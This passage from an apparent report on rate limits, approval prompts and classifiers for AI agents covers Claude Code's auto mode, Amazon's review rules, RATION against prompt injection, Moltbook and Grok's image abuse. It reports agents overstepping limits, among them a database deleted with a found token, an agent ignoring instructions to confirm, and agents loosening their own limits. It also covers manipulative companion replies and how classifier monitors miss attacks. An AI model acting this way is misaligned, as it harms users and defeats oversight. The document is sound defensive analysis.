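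### How a classifier replaced the prompts

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode the classifier replaces most prompts, so a program judges the content of commands, whereas the earlier friction had applied to every command. Users who had already chosen another default kept it. In October the company announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

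As Anthropic described it in March, auto mode handles an action in these steps:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo later.
2. A fast classifier checks everything else, apart from commands that the user has specifically allowed. It leans towards blocking.
3. If the fast check flags an action, a slower one reasons about it before deciding.
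4. If the slower check also objects, the software blocks the action and tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer approach.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic measured its errors in March on three sets of actions:

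| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 real ones) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false positives but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17 percent is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In all 52, Claude had gone further than the user wanted in order to finish a task. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so manual approval had already stopped some of them.

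In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried giving the classifier different instructions, but every change made its results worse overall.

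Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. On Apollo's synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns against expecting the same rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through instructions hidden in material they read, and none succeeded with auto mode on. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it may seem, because such attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode.

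Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has also made classifier approval the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, but that the agent can often find a safer alternative. Only about 7 percent of chats lead to an interruption. These figures measure convenience, and Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the classifier misses.

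Fewer interruptions make agents much more useful for long tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. With fewer interruptions, though, a user may not find out about a missed action until hours later.

### Keeping prompts for rare, irreversible actions

Requiring approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt people far less often. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about eight of every 1,000 actions would need approval. Anthropic used a Claude model to make the estimate and could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

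The case for a human check is strongest where one mistake can do great damage. A classifier that misses 7 percent of dangerous actions is much better than no protection, but it may not be good enough for a company's only copy of its customer records. Anthropic warned in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of production systems, the ones that serve real customers, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to those systems themselves.

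Some of the customers Anthropic promotes as examples of auto mode follow this advice. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, checks every action by hand when working on production systems. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to speak to other people for him. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

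How much protection these rare prompts provide is uncertain. Suppose the classifier misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. A person who catches half of those would reduce the share missed to 5 percent, but one who catches only 5 percent of them, like the testers, would reduce it to 9.5 percent. People probably pay more attention to a rare prompt than to the fiftieth routine one. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and people in Yan's study approved many unrequested actions after seeing no more than 18 prompts. A good test would show similar people the same dangerous command after either a few prompts or a hundred, with the number chosen at random.

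More informative prompts might help as much as less frequent ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes showing whether the user could undo an action, so people don't have to treat every deletion as equally risky. In the survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files without close review. They may have been more careful to begin with, but an explanation of what a command will delete would at least give careful people something to check.

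### Amazon's "controlled friction"

Another way to improve approval is to have a more experienced person give it. Amazon reportedly did this in March 2026, after its shopping website had four serious incidents in one week. One prevented customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Amazon already reviewed code changes, but a special requirement for AI-assisted work was new. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote in an internal note, obtained by CNBC, that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the shopping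 site.

Amazon disputes much of this account. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

The internal documents suggest that managers had at least considered whether AI played a larger role in the outages. Roytburg reports that a briefing for a meeting about the outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. They may have deleted it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Neither version of the briefing shows how many of the incidents would have happened without AI.

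The incident that Amazon acknowledges also shows how hard it is to decide what such a rule should cover. If the rule applied only to code written by AI, it would not cover a change that an engineer made by hand on an AI tool's advice. A rule for all changes to critical systems would cover both, and nobody would have to work out how much AI had contributed, but it would take more of the senior engineers' time.

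There are no published figures on whether controlled friction reduced outages or how much it slowed work. Amazon was repairing other faults at the same time, so it would have needed a comparison with teams that kept the old process to tell whether the friction caused any drop in outages.

Amazon had taken a similar step after a smaller incident in December 2025, which affected a tool that cloud customers use to track their costs. The Financial Times blamed AI, while Amazon blamed an employee's misconfigured access permissions. The company then required a second person to review access to production systems, whether or not AI is involved.

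Senior reviewers can suffer from approval fatigue too, because an agent can write more changes in an hour than a senior engineer can properly check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and 51 percent found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but are soon "doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. He prefers automatic safeguards, narrow permissions for each agent, and records that show which employee is responsible for it. Hembree (2026) notes in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon has a commercial interest in this view, because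 companies can run many more agents if people don't have to approve each action. Brandwine's argument doesn't rule out Amazon's own review requirements, which cover far fewer decisions than a prompt before every command.

### Asking an agent to confirm and forcing it to

People can also tell an agent to ask first, but it may not. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

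An instruction of this kind is only part of the text the model processes, and the model may misinterpret it, give it too little weight or lose track of it during a long task. If the email program had required a click from the researcher before deleting anything, the agent's failure to follow the instruction would not have mattered. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends putting limits outside the agent, in software that applies fixed rules to everything the agent does.

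Claude Code supports both written instructions and enforced rules. A user can write "never force push" in a file of project instructions, which influences Claude and the classifier but doesn't guarantee that they will follow it. The user can also add an "ask" rule, which makes the software show a prompt before the command reaches the classifier. A "deny" rule blocks a command, and individual users can't override one set in employer-managed settings.

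Enforced rules can also have gaps. Suppose a user wants to approve every `git push`, the command that sends code changes to a shared server. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule that looks for commands beginning with those words will miss `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing. An agent may write the command that way for ordinary reasons, without trying to evade the rule. Users can add a check that inspects the entire command.

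A company can avoid the problem by putting the check on the server. AWS recommends settings that block changes to the main version of the code until someone approves them. The server then applies the same rule however the agent phrases its command, although the reviewer still has to read the change.

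## Rate limits, budgets and waiting periods for AI agents

An agent that goes wrong keeps doing damage until someone or something stops it. The total is roughly:

loss = actions per second × seconds until the agent stops × loss per action

An agent that deletes 50 records a second for ten minutes removes 30,000. With a limit of one a second, it removes 600 in the same time. Without the limit, someone would have to stop the agent within 12 seconds to keep the number of deletions to 600. The limit slows legitimate work just as much, so a proper clean-up of 30,000 records takes more than eight hours instead of ten minutes.

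A rate limit has to count what people could lose. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a since-deleted Reddit post in which a developer said Claude Code had removed 48,218 files. A cap of one deleted file per second would have limited the loss in those 103 seconds to 103 files. Limiting the agent to one command per second might not have saved any, because a single command can delete an entire folder.

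### When one action is enough

A rate limit doesn't help if an agent's first action does all the damage. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's computer and sent Railway a single command, which even a limit of one command a day would have allowed. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026).

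A waiting period or an undo window can prevent this kind of loss. With an undo window, the action takes effect at once but people can reverse it for a while. Railway already kept storage for 48 hours after someone deleted it through the dashboard, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent had used, were immediate and final. Railway recovered the data. It then extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the interface (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

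How many mistakes an undo window lets people reverse depends on how soon they notice them. If half of the remaining unnoticed mistakes came to light every 12 hours, a 48-hour window would let people reverse about 94 percent of mistakes, and a one-hour window only about 6 percent. Mistakes are easier to notice with an undo window than with a silent delay, because a missing database breaks things and people start looking for the cause. During a delay the database keeps working, so the service has to warn someone that a deletion is pending.

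Undo windows only work for actions that a service can reverse. Nobody can take back an email that a stranger has read or a password that has leaked, so sending or sharing them needs a delay beforehand. Even when a service can reverse a deletion, users may lose access to the data in the meantime. According to an automated reply in a Railway support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, users can't browse deleted storage or connect it to anything during the 48-hour undo window unless they cancel the deletion.

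### Caps, budgets and holds

Engineers can put limits at several points between an agent and the systems it uses. Many designs have a gateway, a program that receives every request from the agent and decides whether to pass it on.

| Limit | Where it can sit | Ordinary work it gets in the way of |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to each tool | Gateway | Long tasks with many small steps |
| Total money or data | Payment service or network gateway | Large purchases and transfers |
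| New recipients | Mail server | Invitations and announcements |
| Hold before irreversible actions | The service that carries out the action | Urgent payments and deletions |
| Starting further agents | The program that launches agents | Big jobs that split into parts |

*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) found that agents sometimes loosen their own limits during ordinary tasks when they can, so the limits must be kept where agents cannot change them.

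**Caps on calls.** In the experiments in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a gateway limited each task to 400 tool calls and 100 model calls, and each task had to finish within 35 minutes. Total caps like these limit how much damage an agent can do but not how quickly it can do it, since an agent making ten tool calls a second would use all 400 in 40 seconds. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents and defences against them, therefore recommends limiting both short bursts and totals over longer periods.

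A cap that is too tight stops agents from finishing work they would have done well. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, limited how much text a model could produce. In trial runs, even the highest limit cut off successful work by models that reason at length by default, so it had to be raised. The benchmark also uses one program outside the agent to count every request the model actually makes, and another to count every tool call that reaches the test environment.

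**Budgets.** A cap on each action can leave the total unlimited. An agent limited to $200 per payment can still spend $10,000 in 50 payments, while a total budget of $500 would block the third $200 payment. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, gives each agent and session separate budgets for tool calls, changes per time window, text processed by the model, and money.

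A budget for how much data an agent can send out works well against bulk theft but poorly against leaks of small secrets. At 10 megabytes a day, an agent would need 100 days to leak a gigabyte, but a password fits into a few dozen bytes.

Designers also have to decide what happens when the budget runs out. A budget gives an agent "a mechanical point" at which it must stop, ask for help or reverse its changes, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026). Stopping halfway can do harm, for example if the agent has moved half of a company's files to a new server. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes replacing an action that exceeds the budget with a safer version, such as previewing a change to a database instead of making it.

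**New recipients.** Like the virus throttle for worms, a limit on new recipients lets an agent write freely to people its user already corresponds with but slows its contact with others. The limit should count recipients across all messages. *Insuring Every Action* mentions a cap on outside recipients per action, but an agent could get past that cap by sending a hundred separate emails. Even a strict daily limit wouldn't stop an agent from leaking a confidential file to a single recipient. An agent that recruits staff or invites people to an event would need a much higher limit than one that answers customers.

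In the design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway holds a risky call and shows a person the exact command, the reason for it and a preview of its effects. The approval covers only that command and expires. The design requires approval for deletions even on test systems and forbids them on production systems. A hold can also work without an approver, as a fixed wait during which anyone may cancel the call, but this helps only if somebody is watching.

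Some services slow agents down more than people. Railway's command for deleting individual files won't run when an AI agent invokes it, so a person has to run it. The rule applies whatever the files contain, but it depends on recognising that the caller is an agent.

**Further agents.** Limits on each agent mean little if agents can start others. If every agent may start *b* more, and the chain may go *d* levels deep, the total number of agents is:

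(*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1)

If an agent starts three others, and each new agent does the same until there are four levels below the first, there are 121 agents in total. With a limit of 400 tool calls each, they could make 48,400 calls on one task. Limiting the number of levels would help, and so would a single budget that an agent shares with every agent it starts. The shared budget is simpler to reason about because the total stays the same however the work is split, but one part of a job can use too much of it and leave another part with none.

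### What developers use

For *The Perils of Agency* (June 2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build products with AI agents. Few described limits of this kind. Three used action timeouts, which stop an agent that exceeds its expected time or budget. One developer's product stopped after too many rounds, and another's treated a slow tool as if it had not answered.

Fourteen of the 35 participants used action validation, which checks whether the agent did its task correctly, often by having another model judge the output. Because validation is a form of content judgment, judging content was much more common in this group than limiting the timing of actions. Some participants made agents' actions reversible instead.

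These numbers probably understate how common timeouts are, because the researchers asked each developer to map the safeguards for only one risk, and a developer who chose leaks of personal data had little reason to mention timeouts. All the participants also worked for the same company.

The interviews are better evidence about why developers hesitate to add limits. Twenty-two participants said safeguards increased engineering costs, and 12 described trade-offs between safeguards and the agent's performance. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one said. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers often reduce risk by making their products less like agents.

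### RATION: ceilings learned from past tasks

Fitting limits to the task can make them less burdensome. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that does this and tests it against attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. Such an attack may use only permitted actions. For example, an agent with permission to restart a service could be tricked into restarting it so often that the service never works.

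RATION works in these steps:

1. It sorts records of past tasks into categories and notes how many tool calls, how many calls that change something or contact a third party, and how much text each task took. It sets a ceiling for each quantity at the 95th percentile, so about 5 percent of past tasks went over.
2. When a new request comes in, a language model picks the category. It also extracts any limits in the request, such as a named recipient or a maximum of three emails.
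3. An ordinary program then checks every tool call before it runs. It blocks calls that break a limit from the request, or that use a tool outside the list for that category.
4. If a call would exceed one of the ceilings, the program holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that ceiling by half.

The ceilings operate in a content-neutral way because the program only counts. The allowed recipients and the list of tools depend on judgments about the task. The limit of three emails is only partly content-neutral, because a program enforces it by counting but a model has to find it in the request.

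RATION's ceilings are also less strict than the caps described above. After six interventions, a ceiling of ten calls has risen to about 114. The ceilings are therefore closer to a confirmation prompt that the agent itself answers, and they work only if the agent changes its mind.

Du and colleagues tested the system on four sets of simulated tasks:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with RATION | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
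|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION interfered little with ordinary work, and most of the changes in the last column are within the margin of error. None of the 13 other defences in the comparison had both fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks under attack than RATION. Some blocked more attacks on DTap by preventing much of the agent's work. A tool filter cut successful attacks to 11.2 percent, but the agent then completed only 27.3 percent of its tasks under attack, compared with 69.1 percent with RATION.

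Most of the protection came from the judgments. Du and colleagues switched on the parts of the system one at a time and measured successful attacks on AgentDyn and on the telecom tasks in DTap:

| Parts switched on | DTap telecom | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also totals from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
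| Also the neutral ceilings | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The ceilings stopped no further attacks on the telecom tasks, but on AgentDyn they stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks. They were applied last, so they could only stop attacks that had got past everything else, and the test didn't measure their effect alone. They may also have made agents complete fewer tasks on AgentDyn. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 70 to 63.3 percent after the researchers added the ceilings, although the margin of error is about 12 points.

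The exact height of the ceilings made little difference. When Du and colleagues raised them to the highest level in any past task, attacks on AgentDyn still succeeded only 1.0 percent of the time. If this holds elsewhere, companies could set ceilings high enough to rarely interrupt normal work and still catch agents that go far beyond it.

Attackers who knew how RATION worked raised their success rate on the telecom tasks to as much as 15.7 percent, mainly by altering the tool descriptions that RATION relied on. Restoring the original descriptions before each task cut the rate to 1.2 percent. All of these attacks were simulated, and past tasks may be a poorer guide to new ones in real use.

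### Limits on websites instead of blocks

Many websites block other people's agents outright. Cloudflare, which carries more than 16 percent of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Publishers had reason to want this, since in mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with about 14 for Google's search crawler.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, who cite these figures, proposed in June 2026 that websites replace blocking with rate limits. They would change the default from "block unless permitted" to "rate limit unless escalated". An agent would state in each request who operates it, whom it represents and what it wants the page for. The website would then place it in a tier:

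- An anonymous personal agent gets free but limited access, much like an anonymous reader.
- An agent with a subscriber's credentials gets what the subscriber has paid for.
- A crawler that collects training data needs a licence with negotiated terms.
- The website blocks agents only for malicious behaviour.

Each publisher would set its own numbers. The argument for the scheme is that an agent should have the same access as the person it acts for. A block stops both an assistant that reads one article for a subscriber and a program that copies the entire site.

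The weak point is that an agent can misstate its purpose. Bandara and colleagues want operators to sign their requests cryptographically, which would make it harder to impersonate another company's agent. But an agent with a valid signature could still claim to read for one person while collecting training data. The rate limit applies even if the agent misstates its purpose, and a limit that suits one reader makes copying a large site very slow. An operator with thousands of accounts could get around it, as with any per-account limit.

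Rate limits can also make badly designed agents misbehave. In one test by Du and colleagues, a service refused requests because of a rate limit. With no defence in place, the agent responded unsafely in 11.1 percent of runs, for example by searching more widely than the user had authorised. When a page it requested was missing, it responded unsafely in 83.3 percent of runs. The RATION defence prevented all of these unsafe responses. The proposal by Bandara and colleagues is still only a design, so it is unknown how agents would respond to tiered limits across the web.

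### Posting limits on a network of agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell what a limit does. Circulating copies of its instructions for agents give different limits. The version Implexa reproduces allows one post every 30 minutes and 50 comments a day. Smithery's *Moltbook* has the same limit for posts but allows 50 comments an hour.

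Some accounts posted far more than that:

| Accounts | Period | Posts | Maximum at one per 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active author in one sample | 15 days | 6,384 | 720 |
| Most active author in a larger sample | 61 days | 10,235 | 2,928 |
| Two accounts in spam campaigns | 1 day | 7,179 | 96 |

The first figure comes from *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), the second from Ayan's *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), and the third from *When Agents Talk* (2026). Comments show a similar pattern. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent that wrote 6,224 comments over eleven days, nearly half of them less than five seconds after the previous one. That is eleven times the limit in Implexa's copy, but less than half the total Smithery's copy would allow.

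The copies don't show whether the limits changed over time, so the limits may have been looser when these accounts were most active, or Moltbook may not have enforced them. In either case, these accounts can't show whether a posting limit works, but an enforced limit could have cut the two spam accounts to about 1 percent of their posts.

Moltbook also added a puzzle check in early February, after the spam campaigns. According to instructions reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent that posts or comments may have to solve, within five minutes, an arithmetic problem written in scrambled text. Ten failures lead to a suspension. The check can stop a simple script, but a language model can solve such a problem in seconds.

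Per-account limits are less effective when new accounts are easy to create. Ayan found that 73,750 accounts posted for the first time on February 9, the busiest day for posts. Most posts that day were short commands for creating digital tokens.

### Whether limits on contact slow bad instructions

*When Agents Talk* found posts on Moltbook that tried to make agents run untrusted programs or give away credentials. A limit on posting could slow the spread of these instructions by reducing how often one operator can publish them and how often agents that obey them can pass them on.

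The arithmetic for forwarding caps also applies to instructions that spread between AI agents. Here R is the average number of new agents that each reposting agent causes to repost. Suppose 100 agents read each post, and one in 200 follows an instruction to repost it. If each of those agents reposts it five times, R is 2.5 and the instruction keeps spreading. A cap of one repost per agent lowers R to 0.5, and the instruction dies out. But many agents run on the same model, so an instruction that works on one may work on a large share of the others. If half of the readers followed it, R would be 50 even with the cap.

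A limit of one post every 30 minutes only spaces the reposts out, so it mainly gives moderators time to delete the instruction.

Replies are an unlikely route for this kind of spread. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that the average comment received 0.07 replies in Moltbook's first days. Popular posts are a more likely route, because a single post can reach many agents without anyone passing it on. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that 0.49 percent of posts attracted roughly 62 percent of all comments. A limit on posting does not restrict how many agents see a single post, but the site could slow its spread by limiting how many agents it shows the post to each hour.

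To measure how well such limits work, researchers would have to compare groups of agents with different limits and record how many agents read an instruction, how many obeyed it and how many passed it on. Counts of posts and comments are not enough. Even a successful limit would protect only the agents that the instruction had not yet reached.

### Legal ceilings on agency

All these limits apply to what an agent does. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting how much of an agent it is in the first place. They define agency by three properties that they consider separate from intelligence:

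- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
- Independent operation is how far it can proceed without asking people for guidance.
- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

Boddy and Joseph would measure each property from the model's internal activations and adjust it with a "slider". While the model runs, the system would add a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations to raise or lower the property until the measurement reached its target. They expect this to be harder for a deceptive model to defeat than checks on its output.

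Regulators could then require tests before release and set lower limits for sensitive uses. They could also set an absolute ceiling, which Boddy and Joseph compare to emission standards and limits on nuclear material. They justify the ceiling by arguing that even a small chance of catastrophe from a runaway agent may be too high. Like a rate limit, a ceiling would apply whatever the agent's task.

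The most basic objection is that the sliders are only a proposal. Boddy and Joseph hypothesize that the measurements would work, say the approach needs testing across different agents and uses, and don't claim that their three properties are sufficient. A law needs a measurement that companies and regulators can both reproduce, and companies would have a strong incentive to train models that score well on it.

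A low persistence score might not prevent much harm either. An agent with little persistence can still delete a database with its first command. Persistence also makes an agent useful on long tasks, and Boddy and Joseph themselves keep it high, for reliability, in their example of an agent for critical infrastructure. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers could remove the slider.

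A legal limit on actions, such as the number of payments an agent may make in an hour, would be easier to check because an inspector could read the payment records without access to the model. But it would miss dangers that don't show up in a count, which are the ones that most concern Boddy and Joseph.

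## Caps on the use and output of AI models

AI companies also limit how much people can use a model, even when it only answers questions or makes pictures. They can cap the length of a conversation, the time a teenager spends chatting or the number of images a user creates. Publishers, funders and others who receive AI output can instead cap how much they accept from each person.

### Conversation limits

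In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and some long conversations went badly wrong. *Bing Unbound* describes how the chatbot claimed it could bypass people's security and privacy without their noticing. It also declared its love for a New York Times reporter and insisted that the reporter's marriage was loveless.

On February 17, 2023, Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the old conversation. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". Four days later, the company raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*).

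A chatbot writes each reply from the conversation so far, so one strange reply can lead to another. Starting a new session cleared the old text and broke this chain. Users therefore didn't get around the session limit by starting again, whereas they can get around WhatsApp's cap by forwarding a message repeatedly. The daily limit still allowed ten full sessions.

Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure doesn't show how many conversations the cap cut short, because a cap of five turns, or ten messages, also cut off every conversation that would have had between 11 and 49 messages. Microsoft made the announcement as the cap took effect, so it could not yet report whether strange replies became rarer.

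Chatbots now allow much longer conversations, and length can still weaken their safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

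A strict cap on turns would prevent these late failures but would also cut off people in distress mid-conversation.

Limits on time are looser than limits on turns. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. As a step towards that ban, it planned to limit them to two hours a day at first and then to progressively less. At one turn a minute, two hours allows a conversation of 120 turns, 24 times Bing's original limit. A time limit for minors also requires the company to know which users are minors, and a teenager can give a false date of birth.

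Break reminders are milder than caps because users can dismiss them. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest a break during long sessions. TikTok has a similar prompt for teenagers, which interrupts them after 60 minutes by default but lets them enter a passcode and continue. NPR reported in 2024, citing internal documents, that the tool had reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4 percent. People may respond differently to a chatbot than to a video feed, but this result suggests that reminders that take seconds to dismiss would do little to reduce use.

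An app can also undermine a break reminder by pressing users to stay when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that companion apps often answered a goodbye with guilt or a teasing hint of something the user would miss. In the paper's experiments, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

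### Grok's images behind a paywall

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in photos.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four steps that this abuse previously required: finding a tool, obtaining a photo of the victim, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. Grok reduced them to a single public reply. The surge that followed is evidence that abuse can increase when a company removes friction, although Musk also publicised the feature by sharing a picture of himself in a bikini.

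Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images, because it also counted those of men and children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, 101 of which were sexualised images of children.

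X already had a content-neutral limit in place during the surge. It had introduced the image features for free "with daily limits", according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Limiting each user's daily use did not contain the surge because it came from so many users.

On January 8 or 9, X then restricted Grok's replies with images to paying subscribers. This was still content-neutral, because the restriction covered a picture of a sunset as well as a sexualised one. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This rule depends on judging content. It also applied to subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

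The available counts cover different periods and measure different things:

| Dates | Restrictions in force | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| December 25 – January 1 | Daily limits | 53% of images showed people in minimal attire |
| December 31 – January 8 | Daily limits | At least 41% of images were sexualised images of women |
| January 13 – 14 | Paywall, and possibly the content rule | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal attire |
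| February 19 – March 27 | Paywall and content rule | About 3% of image conversations sexualised a real person on request |

The figures for minimal attire, which come from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), allow a rough test of the paywall's effect. Verified users, most of whom pay for a subscription, made 22 percent of the images before the paywall and almost all of them afterwards. Suppose Grok had made 100 images before the paywall, 53 of them showing people in minimal attire. If only the verified users' 22 images remained and those users' requests were typical, about 12 would show people in minimal attire. The number of such images would have fallen by nearly four fifths, but their share would still be 53 percent.

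The paywall alone therefore can't explain the fall in the share to under 10 percent, unless subscribers asked for very different pictures from everyone else. AI Forensics attributes the fall to new safeguards. X may have put the content rule into effect shortly before announcing it, since the announcement described the measures as already in place. The craze may also have been fading. In the example, the content rule would have reduced the 12 images to about two by changing the mix of images, whereas the paywall would have reduced the total number.

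Conger and colleagues confirm that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. But anyone could still use an "edit image" button on pictures uploaded to X, according to Gold's *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*, and the separate Grok app still made pictures for people who didn't pay. The later content rule did not cover Grok's app and website either, and AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people could make far more explicit images there than on X.

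The content rule also failed to stop many sexualised images on X itself. After X introduced it, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. From February to March 2026, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it made an image. A model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human annotator confirmed that in 1,526 of them the user had requested and received a sexualised image of a real person. Many requests changed a photo gradually, such as by altering a dress's fabric or the person's pose, and might have looked harmless on their own.

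The 53 percent and 3 percent in the table measure different things, so they don't show a fall. AI Forensics counted everyone in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before January and say they can't tell whether the abuse increased or decreased.

The 1,526 cases in their data involved 839 users. The 170 users who appeared more than once accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20 percent. Even a stricter cap of one image per user for the entire five weeks could have left as many as 839 cases, or 55 percent, and a single image can be enough to harm the person it shows. A cap might prevent more cases than this suggests, because the sample covers only some of Grok's conversations and many users who appear once may have made other requests.

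Lawmakers and victims called X's paywall on Grok's image generation "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Many critics objected that X was now selling the ability to abuse people. Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* shares this concern but suggests that payment records could help trace offenders.

### Limits on submissions

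AI can also overwhelm people who review submissions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, found that AI tools had let some scientists submit more than 40 grant applications in a single round. Since September 2025, it has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project (NIH, 2025). Training and conference grants are exempt.

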